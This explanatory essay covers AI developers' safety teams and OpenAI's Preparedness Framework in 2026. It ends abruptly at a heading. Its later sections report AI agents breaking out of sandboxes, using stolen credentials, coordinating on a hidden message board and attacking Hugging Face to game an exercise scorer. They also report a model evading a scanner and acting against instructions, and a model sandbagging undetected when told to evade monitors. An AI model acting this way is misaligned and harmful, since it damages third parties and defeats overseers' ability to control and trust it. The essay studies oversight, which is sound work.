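# Organisational independence and risk anticipation in AI developers' safety teams

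## What a safety analysis unit can and cannot do without authority

A safety analysis unit studies the risks of what other teams in its organisation build or run. Airlines, nuclear operators and space agencies have had such units for decades, and the companies that develop large AI models now have them too. Their analysts test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, examine records of how people use it, investigate incidents and report their findings to managers. OpenAI's Preparedness team, for instance, has the task of evaluating whether the company's models could pose severe or catastrophic risks, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its policy of matching safeguards to what its models can do. Researchers at Meta have studied how the company's platforms affect teenagers.

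Many of these units cannot give orders to the teams that build the products, and some cannot even require those teams to report what has gone wrong. The powers a unit lacks strongly affect whether it can foresee a danger or only explain it afterwards.

### Independence, access and decision rights

A unit is independent to the degree that people other than those it assesses set its budget, pay, leadership and agenda. The most visible sign of independence is the reporting line, the chain of managers the unit answers to, but a team that answers to the chief executive may still get its money from a product division. An access right is the power to demand records, data, tests or incident reports from other teams. A decision right is the power to stop, delay or set conditions on another team's work.

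A unit can have independence, access to information or the right to make decisions without having the other two, though people often call all three "independence". If an outside foundation pays for a research group and the board appoints its head, nobody on the product side can cut the group's budget, but without a right to see internal records it learns about a new model when the public does. Analysts inside a product division may be able to open every log and test result, but their director decides their bonuses and nobody has to act on what they find. A manager who must sign off on a launch holds a decision right even if she works for the person who wants to launch and knows only what the launch team put in a two-page summary. Combinations are also common. Internal audit, which checks an organisation's controls and reports to its board, usually has independence and wide access but cannot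 halt a project.

The phrase "no authority over product teams" can mean that a unit cannot assign work to the teams' staff or discipline them, or that it has no power over what the teams report. Government air accident investigators lack only the first kind of authority. They do not manage an airline's pilots, but the law entitles them to the flight recorders. A unit that cannot direct staff is limited in what it can do with a warning, but without power over reports it may have no warning to give.

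### Review and anticipation

Incident review is the analysis of an event that has happened. Anticipation is a dated warning, made before the harm it describes and specific enough that events could prove it wrong. For example, a safety team might predict in a memo dated 1 March that customers will get a model to write working malware within three months of its release. A warning that the model "may be misused" would not count, because it fits almost any future.

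Aviation has a more developed vocabulary for the ground between the two. The *Safety Management Manual* (2018) of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil flying, lists two main ways of finding hazards. The reactive method is to investigate past accidents and incidents. The proactive method is to collect data on lower-consequence events, or on how well a process is performing, to judge whether a hazard could lead to an accident. An airline works reactively when it investigates an aircraft that ran off the end of a runway, and proactively when it counts landings that touched down too far along the runway but ended safely.

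ICAO treats prediction as part of data analysis, although safety specialists often describe it as a third method. Analysts look for relationships between variables in past occurrences and use them to estimate an unknown outcome. The airline might work out from years of landings how the chance of an overrun rises with touchdown distance and rain. This kind of prediction needs a long record of similar events. No such record exists for an ability that no earlier AI model had, so a safety analysis unit has to rely much more on tests and precursors.

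A precursor is a minor event or near miss that shares causes with a possible serious accident. An analyst who reviews one explains the small event and may, in the same document, warn of the large one. Data on precursors can be difficult to obtain. ICAO observes in its guidance on safety data that organisations more often collect detailed data only after an accident, an incident or a close call. Among the sources it recommends for proactive work, flight data is recorded automatically, but staff reports depend on people's willingness to write them.

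### Why review looks easier than prediction

After an accident, an investigator can pick out the precursors and put them in order, and the people who missed them tend to look careless. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome distorts this kind of judgement in three experiments from 1975, later reprinted in a medical journal as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened, which was false for three of the groups. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

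In all 24 comparisons, students who were told that an outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability than students who were not told the outcome. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, with a range from 3.6 to 23.4. In one group's answers on the Gurkha campaign, the estimate for a British victory was 33.8% among students not told the outcome and 57.2% among those told that the British had won. The odds rose from 0.51 to 1.34, a factor of about 2.6, while the average factor across all outcomes was close to 2. Students also weighed the evidence differently. Those who believed the British had won gave much weight to the remark that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it little.

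Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have done had they not known the outcome. The average rise was still 9.2 points, which was not significantly different from the first experiment. In the third experiment, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and they credited those students with foresight they had not shown. Psychologists call this effect hindsight bias. In a related study, people forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

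The paper is famous, but attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a public record of replication attempts, lists three attempts to repeat the study, two of which failed. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the second experiment, in which people try to disregard what they know. That experiment is the closest to an accident investigator's position, so the finding that matters most for incident review has some independent support, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

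People can reasonably change their minds after an accident, because learning that it happened teaches them something about how such accidents come about. Fischhoff accepts this, but he objects that people do not notice the change and so underestimate how surprising the past was. Because of this bias, outsiders will blame a safety analysis unit for missing signs that were faint at the time, and its analysts may sincerely remember a vague worry as a prediction. A dated document is the only good protection against either mistake.

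### An invented example of reporting rates

An invented numerical example illustrates the value of an access right. An accident at an AI developer has five precursors, each in a different team. A single odd event looks like a fluke, so an analyst needs at least two of the five to see a pattern. Each precursor reaches the analyst with probability *p*, independently of the others.

The chance that none arrives is (1 − *p*)⁵, and the chance that exactly one arrives is 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴. The chance of two or more is whatever remains:

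P(two or more) = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴

If reporting is voluntary and teams report 20% of precursors, the chance that the unit receives at least two reports from five precursors is 1 − 0.328 − 0.410 = 0.262, or 26%. If reporting is compulsory and teams report 80%, the chance is 1 − 0.0003 − 0.0064 = 0.9933, or 99%.

| Share of precursors that teams report | None arrives | Exactly one arrives | Two or more arrive |
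|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| 80% | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 99% |

With the same skill, the analyst goes from probably missing the pattern to almost certainly having the material to see it. Under voluntary reporting, the most likely result is that she receives one report and reasonably sets it aside. Her chance of having enough material rises steeply in the middle range of reporting rates, and a rate of about 31% would already make it even.

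It is a strong assumption that the reports are statistically independent. If all five events happened under one manager who discourages reports, the reports would tend to arrive together or not at all. In the extreme case, where either all five arrive or none does, the chance of seeing the pattern equals the reporting rate, 20% or 80%. Compulsory reporting still helps a great deal, but it no longer makes seeing the pattern nearly certain.

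The example also makes the analyst's task look easier than it is, because it contains no irrelevant reports. Real precursors arrive among many harmless oddities, and a rule that brings in four times as many precursors may also bring in four times as many oddities. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about the American surprise at Pearl Harbor that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". The figures of 26% and 99% are therefore the chances that the analyst has enough evidence, and her chances of recognising it are lower.

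Requiring reports does not guarantee an 80% reporting rate either. ICAO considers voluntary reporting important for finding hazards early, and its advice on raising the rate is mostly about trust. It says employers should not punish people on the basis of their reports, and should use the reports only to maintain or improve safety. A developer could reach a high rate that way without compelling anyone. But a unit with no right of access depends on others to build and maintain that trust, and the teams with the most to hide are the most likely to stay silent.

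### Separate from the developers or among them

The case for separating a safety analysis unit from the people it assesses is that pressure to produce can distort judgments of risk. An analyst whose promotion depends on a product launch has an obvious reason to soften a finding or wait for more data. David Woods, an engineer who advised the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, argues in *How to design a safety organization* (2012) that organisations under this pressure first give up work on long-term goals such as safety, and then have trouble seeing that their margins have shrunk. Somebody therefore has to question the managers' own picture of the risk. Because managers will at times try to dominate whoever does so, Woods wants the unit to have its own funding, and leaders chosen and held to account by people outside the normal chain of command.

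The argument for placing the unit among the developers is that it learns of problems earlier. Analysts who work beside engineers hear about a strange test result the day it appears, perhaps before anyone would think to file a report, when the design is still easy to change. OpenAI moved in this direction in July 2026, when it put one executive in charge of both research and safety teams, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026).

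Woods also warns that safety units run a great risk of becoming short of information, because managers who see them as a threat keep them away from real decisions and busy with irrelevant counts. Placing a unit near the top of the organisation can make this worse if it cuts the unit off from daily operations. He also describes a trap he calls "cold water and an empty gun". The unit raises doubts that stop work (the cold water), but has little to offer when the line teams ask how to fix the problem within their deadlines (the empty gun). Managers listen for a while after an accident, then push the unit aside as the memory fades.

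Woods argues that a safety organisation should be independent, involved, informed and informative, and he concedes that these demands conflict. To reconcile them, he would give the unit its own resources to invest in the line teams' safety and a say in selected everyday decisions, such as who grants waivers from a technical standard or what counts as an anomaly. These decision rights would fall well short of command. Woods draws on accident investigations and on an analogy with fisheries and irrigation systems, where the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that several overlapping authorities often manage a shared resource better than a single one. He does not compare organisations that tried different designs, so his scheme is best read as a well-informed proposal.

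Much of the disagreement is about whether engineers can put their early worries in writing. If they can write down most of them, a separate unit with a strong right of access learns nearly everything it would learn by sitting beside them, and it stays free to say unwelcome things. If the useful knowledge is a half-formed unease that people share only with colleagues they trust, no reporting rule will capture it. Woods leans towards the second view, since he thinks that keeping statistics from afar is not enough. But working close to a product team can also distract analysts. Woods cites research on weather forecasters in which the skilled ones began a shift by looking for the unsettled part of the picture, while the less skilled reacted to whatever demands came in. Analysts whom a product team can interrupt all day may end up working like the less skilled forecasters.

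### Five questions for any case

Whether an organisation builds language models, reactors or spacecraft, the same five questions bring out what its safety analysis unit could do:

1. **What could the unit demand to see?** A right to be "consulted" is weaker than a right to open the incident log.
2. **What did it foresee in writing?** Only a dated and specific document counts, because of hindsight bias.
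3. **Who received the warning?** A finding that went to the head of the product in question had a different prospect from one that went to the board.
4. **What could it stop?** The answer may be a release, one feature or nothing at all, and a formal power that nobody has ever used deserves some doubt.
5. **What happened?** This covers both the response to the warning and the harm, if any came.

The answers come from a skewed sample. When somebody ignores a warning and an accident follows, investigators, courts and journalists look for the memo. When managers heed a warning and no accident follows, outsiders have no reason to ask, and the memo usually stays in the company's files. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a unit issues ten warnings. Managers act on four, and nothing goes wrong. They ignore the other six, of which three are false alarms and three come true. The public will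 probably learn only of the last three and conclude that the unit was always right but always ignored, even though managers acted on four of its warnings and at least three were wrong. Developers could correct part of this distortion by publishing dated risk assessments before each release, which would put the false alarms and the warnings that worked on record along with the failures.

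## OpenAI's Preparedness team and the 2026 reorganisation

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in October 2023 to track and forecast severe risks from its models. Two months later it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model counts as dangerous and what the company must then do. Under that version, the team was responsible for research, evaluations, monitoring and "forecasting of risks". It also had to report regularly to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, and recommend changes that would let the company plan ahead.

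Aleksander Madry led the team in May 2024, when OpenAI named him among the staff joining a new safety committee. By December 2025 the company was looking for a new head of preparedness, whose job included anticipating harms from its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The post still existed in May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new laws in California and the European Union, lists a Head of Preparedness and a Head of Safety Systems as separate officers who could propose changes.

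### Thresholds written in advance

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, governed the decisions on GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra described below. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The governance document written for the new laws sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

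OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. The harm must be severe, impossible to bring about with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025, biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities qualified, but persuasion, which the company had tracked before, did not.

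OpenAI keeps a separate list of Research Categories for dangers that researchers cannot yet measure rigorously or that cause no direct harm themselves. It promises to study these dangers but sets no thresholds for them. They include long-range autonomy (a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) and sandbagging (underperforming on a safety test in a way that hides what the model can do).

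Each tracked capability has two thresholds.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a human |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal |
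| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard of protection. It had not written that standard in April 2025. It stated then that it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but this expectation proved wrong 16 months later.

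### From a test result to a decision

The framework sets out the following route for a new model.

1. Staff run the model through automated tests. For each test OpenAI has fixed in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. The testers use a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company.
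3. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is too thin, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attack exercises by experts, laboratory studies or an outside assessment.
4. For a model that has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could come about, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
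5. OpenAI Leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and require reports from Leadership. The board may reverse the decision or order a different course.

The Safety Advisory Group has wide access but almost no decision rights. It receives a report on every covered model, rules on whether borderline models fall under the framework, and approves the threat models (the accounts of how harm could occur) behind the thresholds. But its conclusions are only recommendations, and OpenAI says that Leadership can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints members for renewable one-year terms, so it can drop a member it finds inconvenient by not renewing the term. It also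 picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions.

The Preparedness team is further from the decision than the Safety Advisory Group. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework gives the team no duty by name. The people who run the tests report to the group, which advises Leadership, and Leadership decides.

Only the board committee sits above management, and its independence has changed over time. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with insiders only, which led some observers to expect little or no independent oversight, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* (Peters) reported that, after a 90-day review, it became an independent board committee with authority to delay model launches over safety concerns. OpenAI (2025) described it as overseeing major model releases. Under the 2025 framework, however, the board has the power to reverse a decision,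 while the committee can see, review and demand information.

OpenAI defines dangerous capabilities fairly precisely, but it defines adequate protection much more vaguely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, complained that the High standard left unclear how much assurance against misuse or misbehaviour would be enough, and that its security section lacked accountability. The vagueness matters because Leadership decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Even if a team shows beyond doubt that a model has reached High, the chief executive can still find the safeguards adequate.

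The company also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. To make such a change, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the precautionary "High"

In November 2025 OpenAI's most capable coding model was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI judged the model very capable in cybersecurity but below its High threshold, which it predicted models would cross "in the near future". According to the aggregator Particle News, scores on the company's capture-the-flag tests, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden string, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max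 in November. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* reported that the next coding model was also below the threshold.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, less cautiously called it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users the model for ordinary programming, but did not open unrestricted access for high-risk cybersecurity work or immediately allow full API access, which would let customers automate its use at scale.

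The two statements differ because of the limits of testing. If a model fails tests that any High model ought to pass, that is good evidence that it is not High, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it is, because a test problem is simpler than a defended company network. OpenAI made this point in its governance document, and added that it had treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. This approach may restrict a harmless model, but waiting for proof may mean releasing a dangerous one without safeguards.

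The November forecast did fairly well as foresight. It was dated and referred to a published threshold, and about three months later OpenAI acted as if it had come true. But "in the near future" sets no deadline, and the only confirmation was a precautionary judgement by OpenAI itself. The February designation is even harder to prove wrong, because a later finding that the model had not reached the threshold would not contradict the claim that it *may* have. The designation was still useful because it triggered safeguards before the evidence was complete. A unit that made only falsifiable forecasts would have had to say nothing until it knew more.

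Both statements are also about a capability rather than the harm it could cause. OpenAI predicted that models would soon be able to automate serious cyberattacks, but it did not predict who would use them, against whom, or whether a model might carry out such attacks on its own.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. It published no scores for Astra at this stage, so outsiders could not see the measurements behind the warning.

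OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

This may not have been all that the framework required. In February OpenAI had treated "cannot rule out" as equivalent to High. By the same reasoning, Astra counted as Critical from 7 August, and the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only the work that did not meet its new controls. It could fairly argue that those controls were the missing standard, but then it was writing the standard and judging its own compliance in the same few weeks,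 with the model already built.

The promised update of the framework was late. On 18 August, 11 days after the first warning, OpenAI was still rewriting the document, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Part of the reason for the slowdown was a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by other OpenAI models, so Astra's test results do not fully explain it.

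The designation followed on 1 September, 25 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

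This evidence is much stronger than what OpenAI had for GPT-5.3-Codex, and it bears directly on the wording of the Critical threshold. The August warning therefore succeeded as a dated claim that later evidence could have contradicted. However, it gave OpenAI less than four weeks to prepare. The company restarted its large training run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity use to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

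OpenAI defended the release with evidence about the safeguards. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further filters for the 8.5% that got past the model. The company also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks, with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual protections, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

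The zero failure count offers limited reassurance, because a model may behave well when it can tell that it is being tested. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the tempting tests related to training and to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misconduct. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without detection. OpenAI found this only under such instructions, and it also found Astra less likely overall to violate safety restrictions. Still, a team that predicts danger from test scores depends on the model trying its best. The 2025 framework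 lists deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, as a research problem and proposes that OpenAI use a cautious upper estimate of capability when it cannot get full effort from the model. Such estimates would put more models in the "cannot rule out" category, and OpenAI would have to make more decisions like the one in August.

OpenAI did not mention the advisory group or the board committee in its statements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. Both may have been closely involved, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone argued unsuccessfully for a longer delay.

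In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a later model in the same family, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. At the start of the month, the company had listed staying within scope among the first Astra's improvements. The closest thing to a forecast in its 1 September statement was the remark that the models after Astra would "demand more of us", which is too vague to count. But internal testing found the fault before customers had the model, and OpenAI held back the whole public release. Of the four decisions, this is the clearest case of an internal test result stopping a launch.

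### The July 2026 reorganisation

Four weeks before the first Astra warning, OpenAI moved its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff of the change in a memo, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024 and whose work included the preparedness evaluations, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

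The argument for such a merger is that it helps teams work more closely together. When OpenAI reorganised its research, safety and policy teams in 2024, it said that it wanted to strengthen collaboration and tighten connections across the company. The Astra record gives this argument some support. OpenAI issued a public warning within days of getting new test results, and it said that using Astra internally had shaped the safeguards for customers.

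The argument against the reorganisation is that one executive is now responsible for both the pace of research and the findings that would slow it. OpenAI wrote in August, for example, that meeting the new security standards for training and testing had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". An executive responsible for both may weigh delay against risk more sensibly than two rivals would, but she may also hear of a worrying result first and decide what to do about it before anyone with a different interest learns of it. Leadership also appoints the advisory group, so under the framework a result reaches no one chosen independently of management until it reaches the board.

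OpenAI stopped work after the merger, which counts against the more pessimistic prediction. But the pauses of July and August came straight after the attack on Hugging Face, when any management would have been attentive. David Woods's warning about fading attention concerns the months after that initial period. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision came more than two months after the attack, so it is better evidence, though OpenAI was still under heavy public scrutiny.

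### Whether OpenAI disbanded the team

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper reported that the team's work had been divided among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before a stock-market flotation, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

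An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Next Web had not asked OpenAI for comment before publishing and later conceded that it should have. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

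The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including that responsibility is divided by subject among senior people and that the work continues. OpenAI added that the subject leaders share a manager, whom it had not previously named in this role. The accounts disagree about whether this arrangement is still a team. The dispute is partly about wording, but it would matter if OpenAI had also abolished the shared staff, budget or agenda, and neither account makes clear whether it did. The spokesperson listed three subject leaders and the head of safety but no head of Preparedness, a post that OpenAI had advertised in December and still listed in May.

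For Constantin, the important change was that "no single team now holds the whole picture". One reason to worry about this is OpenAI's 2025 warning, in the framework's entry on cybersecurity, that a model with both strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxes and monitoring, and so damage the company's ability to track every other risk. A cyber specialist and an autonomy specialist could each see half of that danger. Jain or the advisory group might combine the halves, but they read finished reports, and a group that reviews one deployment at a time may never ask about a trend across several.

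On the other hand, subject leaders may know their fields better than a general team would. The warning of 7 August came about a week after the reported break-up, so at least the cyber evaluations had continued. Those evaluations test for risks within one subject, however, and Constantin's worry is about risks that fall between subjects.

The dispute drew attention partly because OpenAI had closed other safety teams. Superalignment, which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had led since July 2023, worked on the risks of future systems. Both men left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind". According to SiliconANGLE, the team's members resigned or joined other teams. OpenAI later closed AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more powerful AI. It also closed Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's stated mission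 to staff and the public.

### Repair or foresight

In an October 2026 essay, David Robinson criticised OpenAI for fixing problems after they appear. The company had already rejected a similar view in August, according to Axios, when it told reporters that its new safety measures were part of a broader tightening as models grew more capable, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack.

Some of the record supports OpenAI. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI set out the extra safeguards and tests it was preparing, and it cited this as a precedent for its handling of Astra. It also forecast High cyber capability before treating any model as having it, and warned about Astra before the public could use it.

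These successes all concern what a model is able to do. Robinson's criticism fits better with questions about what a model will do unasked and whether the company's own controls will hold. OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card that the strict rules for training and testing came after the July attack, to address weaknesses the incident had revealed. The company also based its test of whether Astra would attack surrounding systems on that incident.

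Yet OpenAI had publicly warned of this kind of failure 15 months before the attack, when its 2025 framework described models that bypass sandboxes and monitoring. The warning was general and gave no date or specific system. The framework also listed safeguards and left Leadership to judge whether they were sufficient.

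## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the signs that preceded it

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company's systems. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. These agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity exercises, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI found that they had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

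OpenAI asked two organisations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours of finding each other, they worked out how to produce the answer to any exercise. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly expected it to check how they had obtained their answers.

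The Preparedness Framework gave a general warning about sandboxes. Whether anyone at OpenAI could have made it specific depends on what staff saw between April and July, and whom they told.

Nearly all the evidence on that point comes from OpenAI itself. The three outside investigators spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the period they would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and almost every agent record they read dated from 7 July or later. The earlier incidents and OpenAI's own response were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, although METR states that the removals were not important to its conclusions, except in the places it marks. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to go through the records, and found that its summaries often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

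On the forum LessWrong, some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to these terms. One argued that no other industry would call such a report independent and asked for the kind of access and editorial freedom that American transport accident investigators have. The investigators did receive about 1,300 agent records with the agents' written reasoning intact, and OpenAI invited them back twice when they noted gaps. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains very little about what OpenAI's managers knew.

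### Signs between April and July

OpenAI reconstructed most of this sequence after the attack, so the third column, which shows who noticed each event at the time, matters as much as the second.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to a shared internal service that supplies software, the first known case | Nobody on record | Nothing |
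| Spring, exact date unpublished | A model built for long tasks acts against instructions during internal use | Staff who monitored its use | OpenAI paused access, then restored it with new safeguards |
| 8–13 May | Agents in training try to get online and leave each other notes; one uses a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential | Nobody on record | The notes grew into a message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; some use strangers' credentials to set up pages on Hugging Face | Around this date, an internal team saw message-board use and forbidden internet access | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
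| 26–27 June | Agents take administrator control of the shared service, and a security tool raises an alarm | On-call responders | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The service collapses under the agents' activity | Responders and security leaders | OpenAI rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Agents get online again, set up a new board and share 14 Hugging Face credentials | Nobody on record | The attack began on 11 July |

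OpenAI has no evidence that the late-May activity on Hugging Face, which came from a different research workload, was connected to the July attack. The activity was still a precursor because it had the same causes. The agents lacked something they needed for a task, went outside their environment to find it, and used other people's credentials.

The sequence may also include an event on 18 June, when OpenAI's agents reportedly gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of it only in August. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, mentions foreign government databases with sensitive health information. That may refer to the same event, although the passage names no country and gives no date.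 If the reported dates are right, the access happened more than three weeks before the attack but could not have served as a warning, because nobody at OpenAI knew about it at the time.

### The model that OpenAI did pause

The long-task model is the only case on the list in which a warning sign led OpenAI to stop something. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had given a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored what it did. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on a public website. In another, it tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem, and deliberately evaded a security scanner to do so.

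OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, since each action in a long session can look acceptable by itself. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer needs limited release, close monitoring and the ability to withdraw a model.

This incident review was useful and came early enough to have helped, since the model had been back in use for several weeks by 20 July, when OpenAI published its account. The failures also closely resembled what happened next. A model that kept trying when it met an obstacle had gone looking for other systems' answers. But OpenAI built the new monitor for internal use of that model, and no such monitor was running on the ExploitGym tests in July. OpenAI does not say which unit noticed the problem or who ordered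 the pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether a safety unit learned the lesson but lacked the power to apply it elsewhere, or never heard about it.

### What staff knew about the message board

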